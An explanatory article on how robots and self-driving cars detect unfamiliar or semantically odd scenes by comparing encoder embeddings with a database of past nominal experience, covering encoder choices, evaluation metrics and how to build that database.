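# How robots detect unfamiliar situations by comparing embeddings with past experience

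## What the detector does and why robots need one

Embedding-based novelty detection lets a robot or an autonomous vehicle detect when its surroundings are unlike anything in its past experience. A neural network (the encoder) turns each observation, often a camera image or a text description of one, into a vector of numbers called an embedding. The detector compares that embedding with stored ones from situations that the robot handled well. If even the nearest stored embedding is far away, the detector raises an alarm, and the robot can slow down, stop or switch to a more cautious plan. Engineers call such a component a runtime monitor because it checks a machine-learning system during operation rather than before release. Robots need this check because their learned components can fail without any outward sign.

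### A billboard and a truck

In April 2021, Andy Weedman's Tesla Model 3 kept braking on a stretch of road with no stop sign while he was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. After a few drives he noticed a billboard with a picture of a stop sign. The billboard reminded drivers to stop for school buses, according to Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder*. Futurism's *Tesla Keeps “Slamming on the Brakes” When It Sees Stop Sign* reported that in a follow-up video the car braked from 35 miles per hour to a stop in the middle of the road.

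Two months later, another Model 3 owner, travelling at about 80 miles per hour, filmed the dashboard display showing a stream of traffic lights flying from the truck ahead and over the car. The truck was carrying real but deactivated traffic lights, three of them according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Autopilot Glitch*. This incident is less well documented than the billboard failure, and it was milder than some later accounts suggest. The car never seemed to brake for the lights, according to Futurism's *Who put all these traffic lights in the middle of the road?*, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 533* mentions only the misidentification. However, *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) says that Autopilot disengaged.

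It is hard to say which part of the car was at fault. The vision software correctly detected a stop sign printed on a board, and cars should stop at stop signs. Elhafsi and colleagues argued that the fault lay in the system as a whole, which had no way to take context into account. They noted that common driving datasets do not separate working traffic lights from ones that a driver should ignore. They recreated both scenes in the driving simulator CARLA, with 16 variations on the billboard and 18 on the truck, and reported that these edge cases made the simulated car stop in unsafe places, such as the middle of an intersection or a freeway. The simulations confirm that a car can fail in this way, but they do not show how often commercial cars fail, because the team used a simple planner of their own that obeyed whatever signs the vision software detected.

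Other silent failures begin inside the network. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs has to divide its confidence between the two, so it will label a frog as one or the other, and it may do so with high confidence. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) notes that classification networks are often confidently wrong on inputs unlike their training data. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), which concerns landing aircraft by camera, describes inputs that look valid and yield a confident output but do not activate the internal features on which the model relies. A network's confidence is therefore weak evidence that an input resembles its training data.

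### Unfamiliar inputs, semantic anomalies and failures

Inputs unlike the training data are usually called out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that they come from a different probability distribution. Because that distribution is known only through a finite set of examples, where to draw the boundary is a matter of judgement. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened a set of photographs step by step, and a classifier's accuracy on them fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. It isn't obvious at which step the photographs became OOD.

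In practice, an input is OOD for a particular system if it differs markedly from the data engineers used to build or validate that system. A night-time street is OOD for a drone whose vision model was developed only on daylight images, but not for one that engineers also flew at night. Similarly, *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) observes that a car calibrated for congested streets will fail in different ways from one optimised for rural highways.

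Elhafsi and colleagues, who gave the term "semantic anomaly" this meaning in robotics, define it as an unusual, "tricky" combination of observations that are each in-distribution. For example, trucks and traffic lights are both familiar, but a truck carrying traffic lights is unusual. They argue that even a vision model with perfect estimates of its own uncertainty could detect a stop sign pictured on a billboard without treating it as out-of-distribution (OOD).

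A task failure, by contrast, is an outcome, such as a car stopping on the freeway or a robot arm dropping a cup. Failures also happen on familiar inputs, and many unfamiliar inputs do no harm, so novelty is only a proxy for failure. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework with a similar separation and applies it to runway detection. One monitor checks whether the aircraft is within the operating conditions its designers specified, such as weather or location. An OOD monitor looks for inputs that satisfy those conditions but fall outside the training distribution. An "out-of-model-scope" monitor looks for inputs that this particular model will get wrong, even if they look ordinary. A detector that compares embeddings is an OOD monitor, and people install it in the hope that it will also catch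 semantic anomalies and model errors.

Semantic anomalies are easy for a person to spot, but even software with broad general knowledge has misjudged them. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since superseded, classed a stop sign on a billboard as nominal because the sign was an important safety reminder. It flagged one truck carrying a traffic light, but gave the truck's misalignment as the reason, and it passed another without mentioning the light. Its reasoning about the billboard was sensible, but it lacked knowledge of how an automated car might react to the sign.

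### One pass through the detector

Before the robot sets out, engineers run the encoder over a collection of nominal observations, that is, observations from conditions in which they know that the robot works safely and reliably. The resulting embeddings make up the experience database. Then, at each time step, the detector goes through a short routine. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, give its simplest form:

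1. The encoder turns the current observation into an embedding, e.
2. The detector looks up the stored embedding most similar to e. The measure here is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.
3. It computes a novelty score, s(e) = −max cos(e, eᵢ), where eᵢ runs over the whole database. The minus sign makes a higher score mean a less familiar observation.
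4. It compares the score with a threshold, for instance the value that 95% of nominal observations do not exceed.
5. If the score is above the threshold, it raises an alarm and the robot responds. In the 2024 system, a slower language model then judges whether the anomaly is dangerous.

Suppose a delivery drone has a threshold of −0.90. It approaches an empty landing pad, and the closest stored view has a similarity of 0.96, so the score is −0.96, which is below the threshold, and the drone carries on. The next day another drone is sitting on the pad. The best match now has a similarity of only 0.78, so the score is −0.78, which is above the threshold and triggers an alarm. The alarm shows that the database holds nothing close to this view, but not what is on the pad or whether it matters.

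### Why only nominal data go in

Many researchers have instead collected failures and trained a second network to recognise them. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, call such monitors explicit, and those that need no examples of success or failure implicit. Where failures are plentiful, an explicit monitor has the advantage of learning about failure itself, which is what engineers care about.

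Sinha and colleagues noted in 2022 that it isn't enough for a delivery drone to save its data whenever an incident occurs, because a system reliable enough to deploy has extremely few incidents, even if its components often make errors. Nobody can list all the anomalies in advance either. Jalopnik remarked that Tesla could presumably add a special case for the truck carrying traffic lights, but that this would work only until a different-looking truck carrying them turned up. Teaching cars to ignore stop signs on billboards also creates a new risk that they will ignore a real stop sign in front of a billboard.

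Robots, on the other hand, collect nominal data on every uneventful trip. Learning from these safe examples alone is what machine-learning researchers call one-class classification. The detector fits a boundary around the examples and rejects whatever falls outside it. The stored situations should be ones the robot handled well, not just ones it encountered. Guérin and colleagues found that removing the training examples the monitored network had got wrong improved the monitors.

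Engineers can use nominal data alone to estimate how often the detector will raise a false alarm, but not how many real anomalies it will catch. To estimate that, they need to test it on anomalies, and staged anomalies reflect what the testers thought of.

### From reconstruction error to stored embeddings

Checking whether a driving network's input is familiar dates back at least to 1992, when Dean Pomerleau was training small neural networks to steer a test vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, Pomerleau trained a network both to choose a steering direction and to rebuild its own 30-by-32 input image from the few internal units in its middle layer. (A network that rebuilds its input is called an autoencoder.) Those units could encode only the features common in training, such as road edges, so an atypical road came out garbled. On a quarter-mile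 stretch that began as a one-lane path and became a two-lane street, reconstruction error and steering error rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.92. The system drove faster when the reconstruction was good, and it could switch between networks for different kinds of road. Pomerleau attributed the success to the small number of internal units and the narrow range of training, so the method may not work as well for a large network with broad training.

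*Anytime online novelty and change detection for mobile robots* (Sofman, Neuman and colleagues, 2011) describes outdoor robots that compared what they perceived with inputs from training or from earlier visits to the same place. A robot that found something new could avoid the spot or stop and call for human help.

Deep learning brought autoencoders back into use. Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, paired one with a network that steered a robot using camera images. In familiar kinds of environment, the robot used the steering network and drove 50% faster than a safe baseline. When the autoencoder marked an image as novel, the robot switched to the baseline behaviour and gathered new training data while driving.

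In a 2021 survey, Rahman and colleagues sorted this work into monitors that draw on past experience, monitors that look for inconsistencies between sensors or successive moments, and monitors that rely on uncertainty estimates, a group in which they included OOD detection. They called for methods that consider the whole robot and not just its vision module. Sinha and colleagues made that the theme of their 2022 paper. A drone that misses an unfamiliar bird far away is in less danger than one that misses a nearby tree, and a robot still has to choose an action while its monitor is sounding an alarm.

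In 2023, Elhafsi and colleagues tried to supply the missing context by describing the scene in words to a large language model twice a second and prompting it to identify what might cause the car to make a mistake. In July 2024, Sinha and colleagues replaced that first query with a lookup among stored embeddings from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on very broad data. To their knowledge, they were the first to use such embeddings for runtime monitoring. Their method differs from Richter and Roy's 2017 method mostly in its encoder. Richter and Roy's autoencoder was trained only on the robot's own images, whereas a pretrained encoder is already somewhat sensitive to what a scene means, and the robot's own data are used only to define which scenes are normal.

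### Measuring a detector

The detection rate is the share of anomalous cases that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of nominal cases that it flags. On simulated driving scenes, Sinha and colleagues measured a detection rate of 0.69 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05 for a version with a small language encoder.

Plain accuracy is a poor summary when anomalies are rare. If 10 frames in 1,000 are anomalous, a detector that never raises an alarm is right 99% of the time. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the detection rate with the share of nominal cases that pass unflagged. A detector that never raises an alarm scores (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, and the small-encoder version scores (0.69 + 0.95)/2 = 0.82. Detectors with the same balanced accuracy can still make different errors. In the same test, the earlier method of questioning a language model also scored 0.82, but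 it detected 89% of anomalies and raised false alarms on 26% of nominal cases, compared with 69% and 5% for the small-encoder version.

Unlike these figures, which all depend on the threshold, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous case scores higher than a randomly chosen nominal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If three anomalies score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four nominal cases score 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the anomaly scores higher in 11 of the 12 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Someone still has to choose a threshold. At 0.55 this detector catches two of the three anomalies with no false alarms, while at 0.35 it catches all three but also flags one of the four nominal cases.

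The rarity of anomalies also lowers the share of alarms that are real. In a drive of 10,000 frames, 10 of them anomalous, a detector with the same rates of 0.69 and 0.05 would flag about 7 of the anomalous frames and about 500 of the ordinary ones, so roughly one alarm in seventy would be real.

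## Turning an observation into an embedding

Rates like these depend first on the encoder. If it gives two scenes the same embedding, no novelty score or threshold can separate them. An encoder that is sensitive to irrelevant details, such as clouds and wall colours, causes false alarms. Engineers have tried five main kinds of embedding. A language encoder can embed a written description of the scene. An image encoder can produce one vector for the whole picture, one for each small patch, or one for each object. A robot that already runs on a large neural network can reuse that network's internal features.

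### A description in words

In the text route, an object detector lists what the camera sees, and a language encoder turns the list into a vector. Sinha and colleagues used OWL-ViT, a detector that can look for any object an engineer names. They put its output into a template that also states what kind of robot this is, what it is doing and what the monitor is for, then embedded the whole text. In early trials, they found that an object's label alone did not capture how the object related to the robot or to other things in the scene.

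A description keeps the identity of the objects and any relations it states, such as "traffic light on a truck". It discards colour, texture, lighting and exact layout unless the detector reports them. This is useful when a familiar street has changed only in appearance. But if the detector misses an object, later stages of the system cannot recover it.

In July 2024 the team compared language encoders on three sets of scenarios written entirely in text:

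- 1,551 scenes for a warehouse robot sorting objects on a conveyor belt, with anomalies such as a leaking bleach bottle or two forklifts in collision
- 840 scenes for a self-driving taxi, with anomalies such as a blank speed limit sign
- 18,400 scenes for an air taxi, with anomalies such as a landing site on a burning rooftop

The air taxi was the hardest case because its anomalies were close in meaning to nominal scenes. For example, a "swarming flock of birds" was an anomaly, while a "flying bird" was nominal.

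The nine encoders ranged from BERT-base, with 110 million parameters, to versions of Llama 2 and Mistral with about 7 billion, and included three OpenAI embedding models of undisclosed size. Size mattered less than training: MPNet has the same architecture and size as BERT-base, but its developers trained it specifically to produce embeddings, and it often beat the OpenAI models and BERT-large, which is three times its size. It also came close to the 7-billion-parameter models. On the air-taxi scenes, with 80% of the nominal data in the experience database, MPNet reached an accuracy of 0.93, Mistral 0.94 and OpenAI's Ada 002 0.85. When the team asked GPT-4 directly whether each scene was anomalous, it scored 0.75, or 0.86 when it reasoned through the objects first.

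These conditions were easy for a text encoder because every description was correct and none contained more than three objects. The team's second test used the billboard and truck scenes simulated in CARLA. At the same false-alarm rate of 0.05, Mistral detected 95% of anomalies, for a balanced accuracy of 0.95, while MPNet (the small encoder whose results of 0.69 and 0.82 appeared earlier) fell well behind. MPNet's accuracy dropped as the number of objects in a scene rose, while Mistral's stayed steady. MPNet caught up again on scenes with seven or eight objects, but there were few of those and most were nominal, so the recovery may mean little.

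Both of these text results assume perfect object detection. The team corrected the detector's lists by hand, deleting false detections and adding missed ones. The best text encoder had a mean accuracy of 0.94 with the corrections and only 0.70 without them. This happened because OWL-ViT, which was trained on real photographs, often labelled CARLA's computer-drawn stop signs "an image of a stop sign". That label also fits a stop sign on a billboard, so the text for ordinary scenes became hard to distinguish from the text for anomalous ones. Sinha and colleagues presented the corrected version as a proof of concept for cars with a reliable detector. A detector should do better on real camera images than on simulated ones, but 0.95 is a ceiling for the method, and the gap below it shows how much a text-based monitor's performance depends on the detector.

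### One vector for the whole image

An image encoder computes an embedding directly from an image, without a description. The usual choice is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. Training moved each image's embedding closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other captions, so images that people would caption similarly tend to get similar embeddings.

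On the same driving scenes, CLIP detected 86% of anomalies with a false-alarm rate of 0.05, for a balanced accuracy of 0.90. GPT-4V, the image-reading version of GPT-4, matched that accuracy when it reasoned step by step. Two older detectors built around the car's own object detector reached only 0.67 and 0.64. Mistral reached 0.95, but CLIP worked from the raw images, without corrected lists. CLIP also benefited from a database that contained nominal drives along the same routes. Its vector encodes a scene's appearance as well as its meaning, and it raised far more false alarms on routes missing from the database.

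A single vector works well for detecting changes that fill the view. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) describes a robot that reaches for a door handle while comparing features of its wrist-camera images with those from nominal runs. If somebody covers the camera, the whole picture changes and so does the vector. A small object at the side of a road changes only a small part of the picture, so the vector may barely change.

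In the common transformer versions of CLIP, the network cuts the image into patches and computes a vector for each. A separate summary vector gathers information from all the patches and becomes the embedding. In *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026) traced what information is lost in this process. They used photographs of an object on, beside or under a piece of furniture and tested whether models in the CLIP family could choose the right description. OpenAI's smaller CLIP model was right 62.9% of the time when the object sat on the furniture, near the centre of the image, and 31.9% when it was off to the side or underneath. A larger version fell from 94.2% to 76.7%. All 17 models they tested did worse on the off-centre objects.

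Objects under tables might also be darker or partly hidden, so the team built a second test in which they pasted the same objects, at the same size, into different cells of a grid. Accuracy was still lower for objects away from the centre. When they broke an embedding down into the concepts that contributed to it, "dog" was prominent for a dog in the middle of the picture and absent for a dog at the edge. The patch vectors still held information about the objects at the edges, but the summary vector had lost it because it drew mostly on the centre. Drawing red boxes around detected objects restored some of them to the summary vector and raised one model's off-centre accuracy from 33.5% to 73.5%, but it made OpenAI's smaller CLIP worse.

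An object's size matters as well as its position. In *DetailCLIP* (2022), CLIP's ability to match images with text declined steadily as the largest object took up less of the image. Prominent objects also weaken CLIP's response to others. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) gives examples in which CLIP responds to a plane, a motorcycle or a bus but barely to the person next to it.

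Part of this has a simple geometric explanation. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) found in *How can embedding models bind concepts?* that the embedding of a scene with two objects is roughly the sum of a vector for each object. In one set of computer-generated images, such sums accounted for 75% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings and 78% in those of DINOv2, another image encoder. Each object added to a scene therefore makes up a smaller share of its embedding.

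Suppose each object in a scene contributes a vector of length 1 at right angles to the others. If the database holds a scene with n familiar objects and the new scene adds one unfamiliar object, the cosine similarity between the two scenes is √(n/(n+1)). This is 0.71 with one familiar object, 0.89 with four, 0.91 with five and 0.95 with ten. The delivery drone described earlier raised an alarm when the best match fell below 0.90, so it would detect the unfamiliar object among four familiar ones but miss it among five. If the unfamiliar object is small and its vector is only half as long, the drone would miss it among just two familiar objects, because the similarity is then √(2/2.25), or 0.94. Real embeddings are less regular, and engineers would tune the threshold to them, but an unfamiliar object's share of the embedding still shrinks as the number of familiar objects grows.

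A sum of object vectors also captures little about how the objects are arranged. An image of a truck waiting at traffic lights contains much the same objects as an image of a truck carrying traffic lights, so their embeddings may be close together, which would make semantic anomalies harder to detect. The embeddings do retain some information about arrangement. When Uselis and colleagues let each object's vector depend on its position in the scene, the sums accounted for 84% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings, up from 75%.

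Much of the evidence against CLIP comes from matching images with words, whereas a novelty detector compares images with images. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) reports that once a picture contains more than six to eight objects, its embedding is no closer to the labels of those objects than the embedding of random noise is. The information may still be in the image embedding, however. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) describes simple classifiers that learned to read the attributes of particular objects from CLIP's image embeddings. Their accuracy fell from about 0.9 with two objects to about 0.6 in crowded scenes, which was still well above chance. With CLIP's text embeddings, accuracy stayed above 0.8 throughout, so crowding doesn't necessarily make a text encoder fail, although it did with MPNet. But a trained classifier can learn which direction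 in the embedding space carries the relevant detail, whereas a plain distance adds up differences in every direction, so harmless changes in light and background can hide the faint signal from a small object.

### One vector per patch

If the patch vectors still hold what the summary loses, a detector can keep them all. Most detectors that do this use DINOv2, an encoder that Meta trained on 142 million images without captions. According to *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025), its training combined filling in masked parts of an image with self-distillation, in which one copy of the network learns to match the output of another. Training without captions put less pressure on the network to focus on the one or two things that a caption would mention.

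The procedure came from factory inspection. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) describes it for DINOv2. The database stores every patch vector from the nominal images. For a new image, the detector measures the distance from each patch vector to its nearest stored vector, which yields a map of distances across the image. It averages the largest 1% of those distances to get a single novelty score.

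That last step makes small objects easier to detect. If an unfamiliar object covers three of an image's 256 patches, it makes up about 1% of an average over the whole image but nearly all of an average over the top 1%. The map also shows where the anomaly is, which could help a robot decide whether to steer around it or stop.

Patch vectors keep local appearance and location but capture less about how the parts of a scene fit together. The detector looks up each patch separately, so a patch of a truck and a neighboring patch of a traffic light may each have a good match in a different stored image. The vectors still carry some context because the network combines information across patches before it outputs them.

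### One vector per object

*Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, published in May 2025, tested patches against a more object-centred alternative. Both versions start from DINOv2, which divides each image into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels and gives each a vector of 384 numbers. The first version compares these directly with the stored patches. (The formula printed in the paper takes the best match over all pairs of patches, which one familiar patch of road would satisfy. The published heat maps make it clear that the system scores each patch.)

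In the second version, the detector OWLv2 draws a box around each object, and a segmentation model, SAM2, traces the object's outline inside the box. The system then averages the patch vectors within each outline to get one embedding per object. This treats each object as a unit and reduces the effect of odd patches, but it discards detail within the object. Like the text route, it also depends on another model to find the object.

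Both versions produced scattered false detections, partly because the database was small and partly because SAM2 tended to split objects into fragments. The researchers therefore added a filter that removes any connected flagged region with fewer than a minimum number of pixels. They chose this minimum and the score threshold by experiment.

The test scenes came from CARLA and included the traffic-light trucks, the stop-sign billboards and a third group of objects that do not belong on a road, such as a robot. GPT-4o classified the same images using a written prompt. Each cell below gives the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

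| Scenes | GPT-4o | Patches | Patches, filtered | Objects | Objects, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.33 / 0.03 / 0.47 | 0.36 / 0.49 / 0.32 | 0.36 / 0.36 / 0.36 | 0.37 / 0.27 / 0.40 | 0.44 / 0.17 / 0.51 |
| Traffic lights on trucks | 0.30 / 0.06 / 0.44 | 0.37 / 0.55 / 0.37 | 0.37 / 0.38 / 0.40 | 0.47 / 0.27 / 0.52 | 0.54 / 0.17 / 0.62 |
| Stop signs on billboards | 0.12 / 0.03 / 0.19 | 0.04 / 0.41 / 0.03 | 0.04 / 0.33 / 0.04 | 0.06 / 0.28 / 0.06 | 0.17 / 0.11 / 0.23 |
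| Out-of-place objects | 0.62 / 0.08 / 0.71 | 0.57 / 0.48 / 0.50 | 0.57 / 0.33 / 0.56 | 0.31 / 0.23 / 0.38 | 0.37 / 0.18 / 0.45 |

The filtered object version had the best overall F1 score. The researchers concluded that it performed comparably to GPT-4o, which is true of the F1 scores, but the two make very different errors. The object version raised false alarms on 17% of nominal frames, compared with 3% for GPT-4o. On a road where anomalies are rare, that difference would probably determine which one a driver could tolerate. No method detected the billboards reliably, and the best caught only 17% of them.

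Patch embeddings worked best on the out-of-place objects, which were entirely absent from the database, and worst on billboards, which the database contained. From this the researchers inferred that patch embeddings respond mainly to visual novelty and much less to odd combinations of familiar things. In one example, a Tesla Cybertruck was carrying a traffic light, and the patch version flagged the Cybertruck, a vehicle missing from the database, but not the light. Consistent with this explanation, many of the false alarms fell on patches of vegetation or unusual buildings. The researchers suggested that a larger database would help with those, though it would not obviously help with the billboards, where every part is already familiar.

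The object version did better on the two semantic anomalies, perhaps because outlining a truck together with its cargo of traffic lights produces an embedding unlike that of either object alone. However, the researchers warned that analysing each embedding in isolation may lose the wider context of the scene, which reveals odd combinations. They proposed linking the objects in a graph so that a detector could judge them together.

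A newer image encoder may not help much by itself. *HIVE-Bench* (2026) tests patch features on robot manipulation rather than anomaly detection. When the robot learned from 500 demonstrations, DINOv2 averaged 21.3 and its successor DINOv3 averaged 22.3. With 200 demonstrations, DINOv2 averaged 14.6 and DINOv3 averaged 12.6.

### What it costs to locate the anomaly

Calculated from the table's figures for all scenes, the filtered object version's balanced accuracy is about 0.64, compared with the 0.90 that CLIP reached on similar scenes a year earlier. Most of this gap probably comes from the tests and not from the encoders, because the GPT models show a similar drop, from 0.90 for GPT-4V in the earlier test to 0.65 for its successor, GPT-4o, in this one.

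One likely reason is that the 2025 test also required locating the anomaly. The researchers counted a detection as correct only if the overlap between the flagged region and the true one was at least 30% of the total area the two covered. This would explain how the unfiltered patch version raised alarms on 41% of nominal frames in the billboard scenes but got credit for only 4% of the anomalous ones. It presumably flagged something in many of the anomalous frames, but not the billboard. The overlap requirement may also explain why a filter that can only delete regions raised the object version's detection rate from 0.37 to 0.44, since removing stray fragments improves the overlap. GPT-4o outputs no region, so the researchers cannot have applied the same requirement to it.

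False alarms are also harder to avoid, because each patch can raise one. If each of 256 patches had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 92% of nominal images would contain at least one. Keeping the rate for whole images to 5% would require a rate of about 0.02% per patch. Neighbouring patches resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller, but it still leads engineers to use stricter thresholds or filters. A filter that deletes small regions can also delete a small anomaly.

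Patch embeddings also take more storage. A thousand images need a thousand CLIP vectors or 256,000 DINOv2 patch vectors. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) reports that PatchCore, an inspection method, computes 784 vectors per image, or about 200,000 for a typical product category with 200 to 300 training images. That is too many to search directly, so PatchCore keeps a subset chosen so that no discarded vector is far from a stored one.

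Object embeddings need less space, but they are affected by the errors of two more models, OWLv2 and SAM2. On the CARLA images, OWLv2 often detected the same streetlight several times, and SAM2 then cut it into pieces that resembled nothing in the database. In one example, SAM2 grouped the entire background into a single region. Averaging over such a large region causes the same problem as using one vector for the whole image, and the anomaly stood out less from its surroundings than in the patch version.

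### The robot's own features

All of the encoders described so far are separate from the system that controls the robot. Many newer robots run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a single network that maps camera images and a verbal instruction to movements. A VLA already computes embeddings to produce each action, so a detector can read them with little extra computation. These embeddings are also arguably more relevant than CLIP's, because the robot uses them to choose its next action.

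An engineer first has to choose which part of the network to take the embedding from. *Act, Think or Abstain* (Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci, 2026) compared three options in SmolVLA, a compact VLA: the output of the image encoder, averaged over patches and cameras; the network's embedding of the instruction alone; and the two concatenated. Each fed a small network that decided, before the robot moved, whether it should act, think further or refuse. Averaged over the three decisions, the F1 score was 0.84 for vision, 0.55 for text and 0.86 for the combination. Text did badly because it consists only of the commands given to the robot, which recur often and carry no information about the scene. Adding it to the images still helped slightly, because it lets a detector flag an instruction that does not fit the scene.

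Other methods take features from deeper in the network. *SAFE* (2025) uses the last block before the network converts features into actions. This block produces a separate vector for each output token, or for each future action and each step of computation. *SAFE* tried several ways of merging these vectors into one and kept whichever worked best on validation data. But *DistAL* (O'Mahoney and Havoutis, 2026) found that features taken before a VLA's language model predicted failures better than features taken after it.

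Many VLAs generate movements by starting from random noise and refining it over several steps, so features read close to the output vary from one run to the next even when the scene does not. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) solved this by drawing one sample of noise, keeping it fixed, and reading the features at the first refinement step. The same observation then always gets the same embedding, and the method requires no failure data. The performance of a detector using these features depended heavily on the task. Its area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, was 1.00 on a kitchen task with one VLA and 0.58 on a task with cups with another.

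The information a policy's features retain depends on what the policy needed to learn. *VLA-Scope* (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.82 for a nearest-neighbour detector on VLA features. A classifier that had also seen examples of the changes reached 0.95, and it caught every change of camera position but only 61% of changes in object layout. The robot also failed most often with new camera positions, in 77.5% of episodes, and least often with new layouts, in 27.5%. The features seem to react most strongly to the changes that harm the policy most, which is what an engineer would want, but a comparison of only the most and least harmful changes is weak evidence for a general rule.

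Some failures are barely visible in images. Cameras do not measure grip force, for example, so embeddings of their images do not either. O'Mahoney and Havoutis used a VLA's own vision features to predict failures on two tasks with a real two-armed robot. The AUROC was 0.94 for a task with an Ethernet cable but 0.66 for one with a pen lid, which the robot would grasp correctly and then let slip.

Fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a VLA to particular tasks, can also change what information its features retain. In *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026) had a simulated robot find the stored demonstration frames most similar to its current view and copy the actions that followed them. For most of the VLAs they studied, fine-tuning made the features better for finding useful frames, especially when the scenes had changed. For one, π0, fine-tuning reduced the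 success rate from 86.9% to 17.9%. Its features had collapsed into one cluster per task, so the nearest stored frame still came from the right task but often from the wrong moment in it. The study was about control, but a novelty detector built on such features would probably recognise a familiar task and miss an unfamiliar stage of it.

*Verify, Act, Distill* (2026) suggests that quick tests on stored data can be misleading when choosing an encoder. In a system that used predicted features to choose between candidate actions, DINOv2's features matched or beat SmolVLA's own on every preliminary check, including resistance to image disturbances and how accurately the robot's state could be read from them. But the robot completed 71% of long tasks with SmolVLA's features and only 45% with DINOv2's.

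## Building the experience database

With any encoder, the detector treats everything in its experience database as normal. It raises false alarms on harmless scenes missing from the database and fails to flag scenes that resemble dangerous ones stored by mistake. Engineers therefore have to decide what to store, how much to store, and when to update the database.

### Who decides what is nominal

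Sinha and colleagues assume the robot is fairly mature and has already operated extensively without incident. Their database can include the data engineers used to train the robot and logs from its later deployment.

Training data are convenient because they already exist, but they may not show how the robot itself behaves. Engineers often train robot arms on demonstrations in which a person steers the arm. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) describes an attempt to calibrate failure detectors on such demonstrations to avoid recording extra runs. The detectors flagged successful runs as failures because the robot's own movements took it into states where its prediction errors were larger. The paper's main detector checks whether a robot's successive plans agree and does not compare embeddings, but a database of demonstrations could cause similar false alarms in an embedding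 detector.

Logs record the robot's own behaviour, but somebody has to sort them. *Rollout then Recycle* (2026) is a collection of real-robot episodes that includes 3,118 attempts by seven control policies (the learned programs that choose a robot's actions). Of these, 724 succeeded, 106 were suboptimal and 2,288 failed, so a database built from all of them would consist mostly of failures.

Experience databases usually include only successful episodes. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) treats "nominal" and "successful" as synonyms, and counts an episode as successful if the robot reaches the goal state within a time limit. In practice, whoever writes the success test or labels the episodes decides what is nominal.

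Selecting runs by success alone can admit poor examples of normal behavior. *Unpacking Failure Modes* collected 50 successful runs for each simulated task, then manually removed those with unacceptable behavior, such as jittery movements. Keeping them would have defined jitter as normal and made the detectors less sensitive. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) similarly recommends judging demonstrations on path efficiency, smoothness and time taken, as well as success. Its evidence comes from training rather than monitoring, with policies reproducing about 90% of the unnecessary path length in their demonstrations. But a detector built from the same demonstrations would also treat detours as normal. Counting the suboptimal attempts in *Rollout then Recycle* as successes would make them 13% of the attempts admitted.

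A label for a whole episode is also coarse. A successful drive can include a near miss, and a failed one may begin with several minutes of ordinary driving. In the CARLA data that Sinha and colleagues used, drives in which the car did something unsafe included both nominal and anomalous frames. Labelling each frame keeps the ordinary ones usable, but someone has to decide when the trouble began. It is safer to discard doubtful frames, since uneventful data are easy to replace.

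Engineers can store recorded failures separately from successes. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tests scores that subtract an observation's distance to failed steps from its distance to successful ones. These scores help separate successes from known types of failure, but they can hide a new type. An observation at a distance of 5 from both groups scores 0, and so does one at a distance of 1 from both, even though the first is much less familiar. *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026) proposes storing only successful demonstrations in the reference bank and keeping failures and near misses for testing. This seems the better use of scarce failures for a novelty detector.

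### When the robot or its task changes

Each entry in the database is evidence that a particular robot, running particular software, coped with a particular scene. If engineers replace the encoder, they have to embed every observation again, because vectors from different networks are not comparable, so they need to keep the original images or descriptions. With a detector that uses a VLA's own features, they also have to do this whenever someone fine-tunes the VLA.

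If only the control policy changes, a separate encoder still produces the same embeddings, even though the new policy may fail in scenes that the old one handled. Engineers can find these failures only by testing the new policy on a sample of the stored situations, in simulation or on the robot.

Changes to hardware can be just as hard to see. *Hidden Variables* reports that a robot with miscalibrated joints failed in all 30 trials. Its cameras may well have recorded familiar-looking scenes throughout, in which case a database of images would have contained close matches. The paper recommends recording the calibration version with the data, and engineers could also record the software version and the task. Older data can still be useful. When the training data mixed several calibrations, policies succeeded 66.7% of the time if the mix included a subset that matched the current robot, and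 26.7% if it did not.

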